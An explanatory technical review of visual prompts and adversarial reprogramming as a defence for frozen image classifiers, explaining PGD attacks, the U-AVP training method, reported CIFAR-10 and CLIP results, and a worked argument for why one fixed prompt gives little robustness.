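# Adversarially trained visual prompts and input reprogramming as a defence for frozen image classifiers

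## What is a visual prompt, and what is it asked to defend against?

A visual prompt is a pattern of pixel values that a user trains once on data and then adds to every image before giving it to an image classifier. The classifier is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It is called frozen because its weights stay the same. Visual prompts first attracted interest as a way to adapt large trained networks to new uses while adjusting far fewer numbers than the networks contain.

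Since 2022, a few research groups have tried using visual prompts to defend classifiers against attacks, which are tiny, deliberate changes to an image that can make a classifier give a wrong answer. The established defence is to train the whole network against such changes. A prompt that worked as well would be much more convenient for someone who cannot or does not want to change the network's weights. They could train a pattern on attacked images and add it to every input image. It is still unclear how well this works for an ordinary classifier, meaning one that was not trained on attacked images.

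Such a classifier has essentially no resistance to attack. In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) started with a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, that correctly labelled 94.92% of the test images in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

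### Adversarial examples and how an attacker finds them

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which the classifier gets wrong. Let x be the original image, y its correct class and η the attacker's change. Usually, η may change each colour value of each pixel by at most a budget ε. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the common budgets are ε = 8/255 and ε = 4/255, or about 3% and 1.6% of the full range. The attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, and can choose the most damaging combination of changes within the budget.

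Finding that combination is a search problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent, or PGD, as the attack to measure against. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct class, and it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting change η inside the budget.
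2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value, its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

In symbols, with f for the classifier, each round replaces η by

clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y)), −ε, ε ).

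PGD-20 runs this procedure for 20 rounds. If it fails to find a harmful change to an image, one may still exist.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage of all test images that it still labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Images misclassified without an attack count as wrong in both, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) express robust error as the sum of ordinary error and "boundary error". Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

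The standard defence is adversarial training, which changes the weights θ. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of [ maximum over |η| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + η), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, which PGD approximates in practice. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that search produces. On CIFAR-10, the search used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale). Compared with normal training, this lowered a wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the resulting model had 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20. Each weight update also needed seven extra gradient calculations. The prompt defence keeps the inner search but minimises over the pattern δ instead of the weights.

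### Reprogramming, from attack to tool

Redirecting a frozen network through its input alone began as a way to misuse networks. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made six classifiers count squares. The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They put a 36-pixel picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a 299-pixel image and filled the rest with learned pixel values. They assigned the first ten ImageNet classes to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. All six networks counted correctly at least 97.6% of the time. The same method gave 95 to 97.5% accuracy on handwritten digits and 59 to 69% on CIFAR-10. Elsayed and colleagues worried that people might do this to somebody else's model, for example to steal computing power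 from a public service or turn an AI assistant into a spam bot.

They also explained why reprogramming needs a nonlinear network. In a linear classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so a fixed pattern adds the same constant to that score for every image. The pattern can make the classifier favour one class, but it cannot change how the classifier processes the picture in the middle. In a deep network, the pattern and the picture interact, so the pattern can act as a kind of program. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the network's sensitivity to small changes in the input, which also makes adversarial examples possible. Reprogramming is therefore a slightly odd starting point for a defence, because it uses the same sensitivity that attacks exploit.

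The purpose of reprogramming changed gradually. *Model Reprogramming*, an overview of the field by Pin-Yu Chen (2022), cites work from 2020 onwards that used the method for legitimate ends, especially where data are scarce. In one example, an ImageNet classifier is reprogrammed to detect autism spectrum disorder from graphs of brain activity, with fish classes such as tench and goldfish standing for a positive diagnosis.

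Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, then dropped the adversarial framing. They borrowed the word "prompt" from language models and treated the pattern as a general way to adapt a network its user cannot modify. With CLIP, a network that matches images to text descriptions, a learned pattern raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 54.2% to 78.2%, fairly close to the 83.1% achieved by training a new linear layer on CLIP's internal features. With three conventional image classifiers, the prompt trailed the equivalent linear layer by around 40 percentage points. The defence concerns conventional classifiers, and the prompt is not obviously a powerful tool for adapting them even without an attacker.

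Later in 2022, Chen and colleagues asked whether a prompt could protect a classifier on the task it already performs. *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) then combined a new task with an attacker, testing reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers.

### The forms of a prompt

Zhou and colleagues fit all the common designs into one formula. The classifier receives

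g(x) + M ⊙ δ,

where g brings the image to the size the network expects, δ is the learned pattern, M is a mask of zeros and ones that marks where the pattern applies, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Different choices of g and M give the different forms. For a 32-pixel colour image and a network that expects 224 pixels, they look like this:

| Form | What happens to the image | Learned values |
|---|---|---|
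| Whole image | enlarged to 224 pixels, pattern added everywhere | 150,528 |
| Border, 30 pixels wide | enlarged to 224 pixels, pattern added along the edge only | 69,840 |
| Frame | stays at 32 pixels in the middle, pattern fills the rest | 147,456 |

The figure for the border comes from subtracting the untouched centre from the full image. An image with height H, width W and C colour channels has CHW values, and a border of width p leaves C(H − 2p)(W − 2p) of them alone. The difference is

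2Cp(H + W − 2p).

With C = 3, H = W = 224 and p = 30, the formula gives 69,840. Bahng and colleagues chose the 30-pixel border after comparing borders with square patches at fixed and random positions. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images at their native 32 by 32 pixels and set the border width to 8, which gives 2,304. That border covers three quarters of the image and leaves only the central 16 by 16 pixels clear.

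In the frame form, the original image keeps all its pixels but fills only about 2% of the network's input area, and the learned pattern fills the rest.

Papers use the terms "padding" and "watermarking" inconsistently. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) defines padding as putting trainable values in an outer frame that leaves the image intact, and watermarking as laying them over the image. But Bahng and colleagues call their border "padding" even though it lies on top of the enlarged image. Zhou and colleagues list that work under watermarking, as do Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) in *You Only Reprogram Once*. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check whether the original image was shrunk, covered or left alone.

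The prompt need not be subtle, whatever its form. Chen and colleagues require only that the image plus the prompt stay within the valid pixel range, so the defender's pattern can be many times stronger than any perturbation the attacker is allowed to add.

Visual prompts are also easily confused with a family of methods that has nearly the same name. A vision transformer first cuts an image into patches and converts each patch into a vector, called a token. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022) leaves the pixels unchanged and inserts a few extra learned vectors among those tokens. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, complain that researchers use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably. They distinguish the two by whether the learned numbers go into the pixels or into the token sequence inside the network. Inserting tokens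 requires access to the inside of the model every time it runs, whereas a trained pixel prompt requires only the ability to edit the image. Robustness results for one kind are weak evidence about the robustness of the other.

### Reading the answer on a new task

A classifier reprogrammed for a new task needs a label mapping, which translates its original classes into the new ones. A classifier that stays on its original task doesn't need one, because its outputs already correspond to the right classes. There are two kinds of label mapping.

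A one-to-one mapping assigns each new class a single old class, as with the ostrich and the ten squares. If an ImageNet classifier is reprogrammed for CIFAR-10, the mapping uses only ten of its 1,000 outputs. Researchers choose the pairs at random or based on which old class the network tends to output for each new one.

The other kind is a learned linear layer, which computes each new class score as a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant. For ten new classes and 1,000 old ones, this adds 10,010 learned parameters. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, both kinds multiply the output by a matrix W. The one-to-one kind restricts the entries of W to 0 and 1, with at most one 1 in each row.

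The mapping can account for much of a reprogrammed classifier's accuracy, so the prompt should not get all the credit. Li and colleagues compared average accuracy over 12 datasets for a frozen ResNet-18 with a padding prompt. Training a linear layer together with the prompt for 200 epochs (full passes through the training data) gave 56.3%. When they instead left the prompt at its starting value and calculated the linear layer directly from the averages and covariance of the network's outputs, in one pass through the data, accuracy was 68.6%. These figures are for clean images only.

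### What the attacker knows and when the attacker moves

A defence means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change. The one that goes with visual prompts is demanding. The attacker knows the classifier's weights, the prompt and the label mapping if there is one. The attacker alters the image first, and the defender adds the prompt afterwards, so that the network receives x + η + δ. Chen and colleagues write the attack accordingly:

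maximise L(f(x + η + δ), y) over all η with |η| ≤ ε.

Since the loss includes the prompt δ, the attacker's gradient depends on it, and the attacker uses PGD to search for the perturbation that most increases the loss with the prompt in place. The attacker cannot remove or overwrite the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues use the same order of steps on new tasks. The attacker perturbs the original small image before it is enlarged or framed. For CIFAR-10, this means the attacker can change 3,072 values in every form of the prompt but cannot change a frame.

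The defender's pattern can be large and conspicuous, while the attacker can make only a tiny change to an image. But the defender has to fix the pattern before any test image arrives, so the attacker can tailor the change to each image, knowing the finished prompt.

The attacker is given the prompt because a defence that relies on hiding it would hold only while the pattern stayed secret, and a single pattern added to every image is hard to keep secret. Results from Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show how much this assumption matters. The network kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step attack computed on the network itself, 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy and the images transferred, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, when the copy had only normal training. The network and the perturbation budget were the same in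 all three tests. An evaluation that attacked the bare classifier and added the prompt only afterwards would probably overstate the prompt's robustness in a similar way.

### Why 10% can mean nothing

The trivial baseline for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, which a classifier can reach by outputting "cat" for every picture. No perturbation can change its output, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at any budget. Both equal the share of cats in the test set, which is 10% because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. The undefended ResNet-18 from the beginning is right about almost every normal photograph, but its robust accuracy is 0%.

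Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which a classifier that ignores its input has the best possible robust accuracy. They divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals of length ε and label them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows these labels makes no mistakes on clean data, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can always carry it into a neighbouring interval, so the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attacker.

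When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits against PGD, the networks converged to predicting one fixed class, although they could learn the digits accurately from unattacked images. They attributed this to limited capacity: the networks were too small to be both accurate and robust, and training sacrificed accuracy. A prompt with a few thousand learned values could plausibly fail in the same way.

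Zhou and colleagues report a very similar result for reprogramming. They used an ordinary vision transformer with a prompt over the whole enlarged image and a random one-to-one mapping, and tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 equal classes, so guessing gives 1% accuracy. Training on clean images gave 19.15% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. Training on attacked images gave 1.15% and 1.01%. Robust accuracy rose, but the classifier was now doing little better than guessing on both clean and attacked images.

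Robust accuracy is therefore only informative alongside the clean accuracy and the floor for that dataset. Where classes differ in size, as in the 43-class traffic-sign set GTSRB, the floor is the share of the most common class, which is higher than one in 43. Scores moderately above the floor also call for some caution. A CIFAR-10 classifier that could reliably tell animals from vehicles under attack, but not one animal or vehicle from another, could score 20% by labelling every animal "cat" and every vehicle "truck".

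## How is one prompt trained against attacks, and what does it gain?

Chen and colleagues gave the name universal adversarial visual prompting, or U-AVP, to min-max training of one prompt that every image shares. It looks for the δ that minimises

λ · average of L(f(x + δ), y) + average of [ maximum over |η| ≤ ε of L(f(x + η + δ), y) ],

where both averages run over the training images. The first term is the loss on clean images with the prompt added. The second is the loss on the same images after an attacker, who knows the prompt, has picked the worst η within the budget for each one.

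The weight λ sets how much clean accuracy counts. A very large λ gives ordinary visual prompting, because the attacked images hardly matter. With λ close to zero, the prompt trains almost entirely on attacked images. Chen and colleagues set λ = 1, so the two terms count equally.

A prompt can do better on this objective than no prompt at all by leaving the network undecided about every image, even though this doesn't help the network recognise any attacked image. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, on every image, attacked or not, so its total at λ = 1 is about 4.6. An ordinary classifier has a loss near zero on most clean images, but an attacker can make it confidently wrong. If it then gives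 the correct class a probability of one in a million, its loss on the attacked image is 13.8.

### The training loop

Training alternates between the attacker's search and the defender's update:

1. Take a batch of training images and hold the current prompt δ fixed.
2. Run PGD-10 on each image with the prompt in place. Each image gets its own perturbation η, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Work out how the loss on the clean and attacked images changes with each value of δ. The gradients pass back through the whole network to the pixels, but the weights don't change.
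4. Average these gradients over the images and move δ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping pixel values in the valid range.
5. Go on to the next batch, and compute new perturbations against the new prompt.

On any pixel that the prompt covers, the attacker and the defender use the same gradient, because the loss depends only on the sum x + η + δ, and a small change in η has the same effect as an equal change in δ. The attacker follows this gradient uphill for one image at a time, while the defender averages it over all the images and then follows the average downhill.

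Training the prompt still takes a fair amount of computation. Each update needs ten gradient calculations for the attack and then one to change δ, whereas Mądry and colleagues needed seven for the attack when they trained a whole network. But an 8-pixel border on a CIFAR-10 image has only 2,304 values to learn, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. After training, the defence takes one addition per image, and the same classifier can run with or without it.

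### What the prompt gained on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tried this with the 8-pixel border on the ordinary ResNet-18, which has 94.92% clean accuracy. They tested it with up to 100 steps of PGD at the training budget of 8/255. The last row of the table shows the constant-answer floor for comparison.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, PGD-10 (%) | Robust, PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
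| No prompt | 94.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt trained on clean images | 94.48 | 0 | 0 |
| U-AVP | 27.75 | 16.9 | 16.7 |
| Same answer for every image | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second row is a control, a prompt trained without attacks. It barely affects clean accuracy and gives no protection, so U-AVP's robust accuracy must come from the adversarial term in the objective.

The gain isn't worth the loss in ordinary accuracy, though. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the number of mistakes without an attack rises from 508 to 7,225. Under the 100-step attack, the classifier gets 1,670 images right, while answering "cat" every time would get 1,000.

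Under PGD-20, U-AVP's accuracy falls from 27.75% to 16.81%, so it keeps about 61% of its correct answers. The adversarially trained wide ResNet from Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 45.8% at the same budget, keeping about 52%. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean a better defence, because a classifier that always gives the same answer keeps 100%. The prompt has probably made the network less responsive to the image in general, including to an attacker's changes.

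Chen and colleagues call U-AVP ineffective, blame the limited capacity of a pattern that is the same for every image, and go on to give each class its own prompt. They tested only one network, one dataset, one border width and one value of λ, which leaves some doubt about how bad a single prompt has to be. Changing λ would presumably move the result between the clean-trained prompt and something close to a constant answer, and testing one value doesn't show whether another would work better. The near-identical scores at 10 and 100 steps suggest that running PGD for longer wouldn't hurt the prompt much more, but a different kind of attack still might.

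A later attempt had even worse results. *TARP-VP* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six pretrained networks, including two ResNets and a vision transformer, to classify CIFAR-10. It placed each image inside a learned frame and added a learned linear layer to translate the outputs. When the frame and layer were trained on clean images, clean accuracy was between 81% and 98%. With adversarial training, it fell to between 12% and 41%, and accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.8% for one network and 0% for the other five, far below the 10% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. One network was nearly useless on clean images and still got every attacked image wrong. These networks were also learning a new task, so this isn't a direct repeat of the U-AVP experiment, but it does show that losing most of the clean accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness.

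### The same method on CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors. It learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its matching text similar vectors. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the picture's.

CLIP therefore has no fixed output layer. If v(x) is the vector for image x and t_j the vector for the sentence describing class j, the score of class j is the cosine of the angle between them, and the probability of class j is

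p_j(x) = exp(cos(v(x), t_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(v(x), t_k)/τ),

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest score. The visual prompt goes on the image as before and leaves the sentences alone. With the loss L = −log p_y, the objective becomes

minimise over δ the average of [ L(x + δ, y) + L(x + η + δ, y) ],

with η again an attack perturbation within the budget. This is the U-AVP objective with λ = 1.

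The most complete figures come from Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*. They proposed a method that learns the text instead of the pixels, and ran adversarial visual prompting for comparison. They used CLIP with a ViT-B/32 vision transformer as its image encoder, on 11 datasets ranging from ImageNet to pets, cars, textures and satellite photographs. They trained with a three-step attack and tested with PGD-100. The prompt was a border 52 pixels wide, which leaves about 29% of a 224-pixel image clear.

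Before any prompt training began, the weights of CLIP's image encoder had gone through adversarial training with a method called TeCoA. In the table below, the row without a visual prompt shows what those weights achieve with hand-written sentences, averaged over the 11 datasets.

| Training images per class | Clean, ε = 1/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 1/255 (%) | Clean, ε = 4/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 4/255 (%) |
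|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visual prompt | 45.2 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 44.6 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 45.0 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 45.7 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 11.3 |
| All (100 for ImageNet) | 50.6 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 13.1 |

Random guessing would average roughly 2% on these datasets, and all of these scores are well above that. With up to 16 images per class, the prompt changes robust accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.5 points. With all the training images, it adds 6.9 points at the smaller budget and 2.8 at the larger one. Clean accuracy also rises, a very different result from the ResNet-18's.

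That rise in clean accuracy makes the robust gain harder to interpret. At ε = 1/255, training the prompt on the full training set adds 5.4 points of clean accuracy and 6.9 points of robust accuracy. A prompt that only made CLIP better at recognising a particular dataset would raise both numbers, because an attack can't fail on an image that CLIP already misclassifies. Comparing it with a prompt trained only on clean images, using the same robust encoder, would help separate the two effects, but Li, Guan and colleagues didn't include one.

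*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for six of the 11 datasets individually, with the same kind of robust encoder. At ε = 1/255 with all the training images, robust accuracy on Stanford Cars rose from 12.30% to 19.25%, and clean accuracy rose from 25.31% to 31.84%. Both measures also improved on the food and aircraft datasets. Robust accuracy rose only from 38.49% to 38.85% on ImageNet, and fell slightly on pets, from 58.63% to 58.52%. TeCoA had already trained the encoder on ImageNet, so a prompt probably had little to add there.

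The average gain over these six datasets is only about 3 points. If the two papers report the same baseline, which seems likely because their numbers match, the average gain on the other five datasets must be 11 or 12 points. Gains vary widely around the overall average, so anyone considering such a prompt would want to test it on their own data.

At ε = 4/255, the prompt's effect looks more like a real gain in robustness. On ImageNet with 100 images per class, Yang and colleagues report that robust accuracy rose from 10.28% to 11.32%, while clean accuracy fell from 39.63% to 39.53%. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, robust accuracy rose from 42.76% to 46.33% and clean accuracy hardly changed. The gains are small, but better adaptation to the dataset can't explain them.

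They also carry over to other images. Li, Guan and colleagues trained a prompt on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 with 16 images per class, then tested it on four datasets that show ImageNet classes in different styles or settings. Robust accuracy rose on all four. On sketches, it rose from 7.21% to 7.69%, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.01 points. They also trained a prompt on 100 ImageNet images per class and used it unchanged on the other ten datasets, whose classes it had never seen. Average robust accuracy on those ten was 11.2%, compared with 10.4% for the robust encoder alone, and clean accuracy stayed at 31.4%. The gain on ImageNet itself was only 1 point, so most of the little that the prompt learned seems to apply beyond ImageNet.

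These figures may understate how well the method can work. Li, Guan and colleagues specify in their appendix that the training attack is independent of the visual prompt. If the code followed that description, the prompt was trained on perturbations aimed at a slightly different classifier from the one it was meant to protect, whereas U-AVP attacks through the current prompt at every step. For text prompts, Li, Guan and colleagues found that recomputing the attack against the latest prompt gave 20.2% average robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 with 16 images per class, compared with 12.3% when computing it against a fixed standard sentence. Pixel prompts might also benefit from recomputing the attack, though it's hard to say by how much.

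### Pixels compared with other things to train

Even allowing for that, the pixel prompt did poorly compared with other ways of adapting the same frozen encoders. Li, Guan and colleagues' method replaces the words around the class name with 16 learned vectors. With all the training images and ε = 4/255, it reached 54.9% clean and 24.8% robust accuracy when all classes shared the vectors, and 59.4% and 27.0% when each class had its own. Training a linear layer on the image vectors, without the text encoder, gave 54.9% and 27.5%. The pixel prompt reached only 34.4% and 13.1%.

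Adding a visual prompt to the shared text vectors raised robust accuracy from 24.8% to 25.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%. The two seem to be only slightly complementary.

The pixel prompt does better than the linear layer when data are very scarce, mainly because it has little effect. With one training image per class at ε = 4/255, the linear layer reduced clean accuracy from 33.0% to 19.2% and robust accuracy from 10.3% to 8.5%, while the pixel prompt changed each by no more than a percentage point.

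Ordinary CLIP, whose weights have had no adversarial training, is the case closest to the original idea of protecting somebody else's classifier without touching its weights. Li, Guan and colleagues observed that neither visual prompts nor the other lightweight methods they tried could effectively make it robust. On the same 11 datasets at ε = 1/255, *TAPT* (2024) reports an average of 3.6% under PGD for ordinary CLIP with the ViT-B/32 encoder. The robust encoder averages 32.1%, more than 28 points higher, and the best visual prompt adds another 6.9 points, so most of the robustness in the CLIP table comes from changing the weights.

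One result seems to contradict this. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which trains CLIP to match the vector of an attacked image with the sentence for its correct class. They applied it in two ways, by fine-tuning the weights and by what they call visual prompt tuning. Fine-tuning worked better with this text-guided loss, and prompt tuning worked better without text. On the project's code page, *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023), they list the following scores:

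| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 64.56 | 6.57 |
| TeCoA with prompting | 53.00 | 32.00 |
| TeCoA with fine-tuning | 55.97 | 38.18 |

Starting from ordinary CLIP, prompting here raises robust accuracy by 25 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 12. The code's instructions have users replace two of CLIP's own files so that it can accept appended tokens, so at least part of the prompt goes inside the network. The result would be very good for a prompt made only of pixels, but it is poor evidence of what such a prompt could do.

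Yang and colleagues also added learned tokens to the first nine layers of both encoders and trained them to keep predictions consistent between clean and attacked images. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with 100 images per class, this method reached 65.67% clean and 24.48% robust accuracy, compared with 39.53% and 11.32% for the pixel prompt with the same amount of data.

Several newer defences for CLIP act only when an image arrives. *TAPT* and *TAME* (2026) tune prompts at test time, and Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *TTP*, use padding at test time to detect attacked images and adapt to them. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) responds to an attack with a counterattack on the image. Its supplement reports that weak random noise moves an attacked image's vector unusually little, as though the attack had trapped it, while strong enough noise suddenly moves it disproportionately far.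 The vectors of clean images drift more steadily as the noise grows. A defender who works on each image separately can look for this difference and respond to it, though this takes extra computation every time, whereas a fixed prompt adds the same pattern to every image, attacked or not.

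## Why does one fixed prompt do so little against attacks made for each image?

Chen and colleagues blame U-AVP's poor result on the "limited learning capacity" of a prompt that must be the same for every image. Attackers make a new perturbation for each image, and one pattern can't be trained to counter them all. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that adversarial training may add only limited robustness to reprogramming because there are so few values to train.

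Neither paper identifies exactly what the prompt lacks the capacity to do. Simple algebra suggests that the number of learned values matters less than where they act. A prompt shifts the input to the network's first layer, but it doesn't change the weights that turn a tiny perturbation into a large change in the scores.

### The linear case

Consider a classifier with two classes that computes a single score, w·x + b. Here w·x is a weighted sum of the pixel values and b is a constant called the bias. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. With a prompt, the score becomes

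w·(x + δ) + b = w·x + (b + w·δ).

The term w·δ is a single number, and it is the same for every image. However many pixel values the defender trains, the result is just a new bias. That is why reprogramming needs a nonlinear network, and it also has a consequence for defence. The attacker's best move is to lower every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and raise every one that has a negative weight by ε. This reduces the score by

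ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where d is the number of pixel values. The prompt δ doesn't appear in this expression. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an average |w| of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attacker can move the score by about 0.96, whatever the prompt.

An image withstands the attack only if its score is on the correct side of zero by more than the attack can shift it. The prompt moves all the scores in the same direction, so it makes one class harder to attack and the other easier. A strong enough prompt puts every image in the same class, which gives 50% robust accuracy if the classes are equal in size. Adversarial training of the weights can do better because it can reduce the sum of their absolute values, or move weight towards pixels that separate the classes well. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between any two class scores.

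### What a prompt changes in a deep network

The first layer of a deep network also starts with weighted sums. If the matrix W holds its weights and the vector b its biases, then

W(x + δ) + b = Wx + (b + Wδ).

So, ignoring clipping, adding a prompt has exactly the same effect as changing the first layer's biases. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, construct prompts by choosing the biases they want and then solving for the pixels that produce them. The equation also covers convolutional layers, where the change in bias can vary across the image.

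In a deep network, biases can affect how sensitive the scores are to an attack. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(u) = max(u, 0). A unit whose input is well below zero is off, and a small perturbation can't turn it on. As long as the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear classifier, and the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels is

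W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … v.

The W matrices are the weights of successive layers, v holds the final weights for the class, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A prompt can't change any W or v, so it can reduce the network's sensitivity only by turning units on or off, which changes the D matrices. If it turns off too many, it blocks the content of the image along with the attack.

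The prompt also has limited control over which units it turns off. The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 has 64 filters in its first layer, each applied at 32 × 32 positions, which gives 65,536 units. An 8-pixel border has 2,304 values, so it can change those units' biases in at most 2,304 independent ways, about 3.5% of what freely chosen biases would allow. Each filter covers a patch of only 3 × 3 pixels. At the central 14 × 14 positions, this patch doesn't overlap the border, so the first layer responds to an attack exactly as it would without the prompt. The prompt can affect how the network processes this region only in later layers, which combine information from larger areas.

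Clipping is one way around this argument. If the defender adds a very large value to a pixel and then clips the result to the valid range, the pixel becomes pure white in every image and the attacker can no longer change it. This gives some protection, but only by deleting part of the picture. If every pixel in a border were whitened this way, the classifier would have to work from the middle quarter of the image. Some of U-AVP's robustness may come from this effect, though it's hard to say how much.

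### A small worked example

An invented network with two inputs, r and u, shows what a prompt can't do. Its score is

r + 10 · (relu(u) − relu(−u)),

and a positive score means class A. The input r is a fairly reliable feature. The input u carries much less information, but the network gives it ten times the weight. Suppose a typical class A image has r = 0.5 and u = 0.05, a typical class B image has r = −0.5 and u = −0.05, and the attacker can move each input by ε = 0.1.

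For the class A image, the clean score is 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.0. The attacker lowers r to 0.4 and u to −0.05, so the score falls to 0.4 + 10 × (−0.05) = −0.1 and the classifier gets the image wrong. The change in u accounts for 1.0 of the 1.1 drop in the score.

Now suppose the defender could freely choose the biases of the two ReLU units and set both to −0.2. The units would compute relu(u − 0.2) and relu(−u − 0.2). Under attack, u stays between −0.15 and 0.15 for both images, so both units would always output 0. Only r would remain, and the attacked class A image would score 0.4.

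A prompt can't keep both units off under attack. Adding an amount c to u gives one unit relu(u + c) and the other relu(−u − c), so their biases move in opposite directions. Keeping both off would require c to be at most −0.15 and at least 0.15 at the same time. The table shows the result for c = 0.02.

| Defence | Class A, clean | Class A, attacked | Class B, clean | Class B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
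| None | 1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt, +0.02 on u | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Free biases, −0.2 on both units | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The prompt protects class A but leaves class B worse off. It raises robust accuracy from 0% to 50%, but always answering "A" would also give 50%. Free biases protect both classes. The attacker can still move the prompted score by 1.1, as much as without a defence.

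This example is rather unfair to prompts, because relu(u) − relu(−u) is just u, and the network is really a linear classifier. Changing one weight gives a different result. Let the score be

r + 10 · relu(u) − 2 · relu(−u),

so that the network is five times less sensitive to u when u is negative. Without a prompt, the class B image still fails: its score goes from −0.6 to 0.1 under attack. A prompt that adds −0.3 to u keeps u negative for both images, even under attack. Adding 0.6 to r makes up for the constant change in the score. The score is then r + 2u, and the attacked images score 0.3 and −0.3, both correct. A prompt can therefore give real robustness if the network already has a less sensitive region that still separates the classes, and if one shift moves most images into it.

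Only experiments can show whether ordinary image classifiers have such regions. U-AVP's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 16.7%, above the 10% a network would get by giving every image the same answer, so its prompt does more than that. But this doesn't prove that the network became less sensitive. A prompt that suppressed every class except cat and ship could get 20% robust accuracy without reducing any gradient, if an attacker couldn't turn either one into the other. U-AVP's low clean accuracy fits this kind of explanation fairly well, and a breakdown of its answers by class would help test it.

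The argument is also weaker for vision transformers. Their first step is linear, so the prompt still acts as a change of bias there. But later layers contain attention, which sets how much each patch of the image contributes to the others, and normalisation, which rescales each patch's values. Both depend on the input, so a prompt can change sensitivity by more than turning units on and off. A trained linear output layer also avoids the restriction, because it adds new weights after the frozen ones.

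### The attacker moves second

The order of moves makes the defender's job harder still, because the attacker tailors each η after the defender has fixed the prompt δ. If the attacker had to commit first to a single perturbation η for all images, a defender who knew η could set δ = −η and cancel the attack completely. A defender who knew the η for each image could do the same for each one. Because a fixed prompt is chosen in advance, it has to work against every perturbation within the budget.

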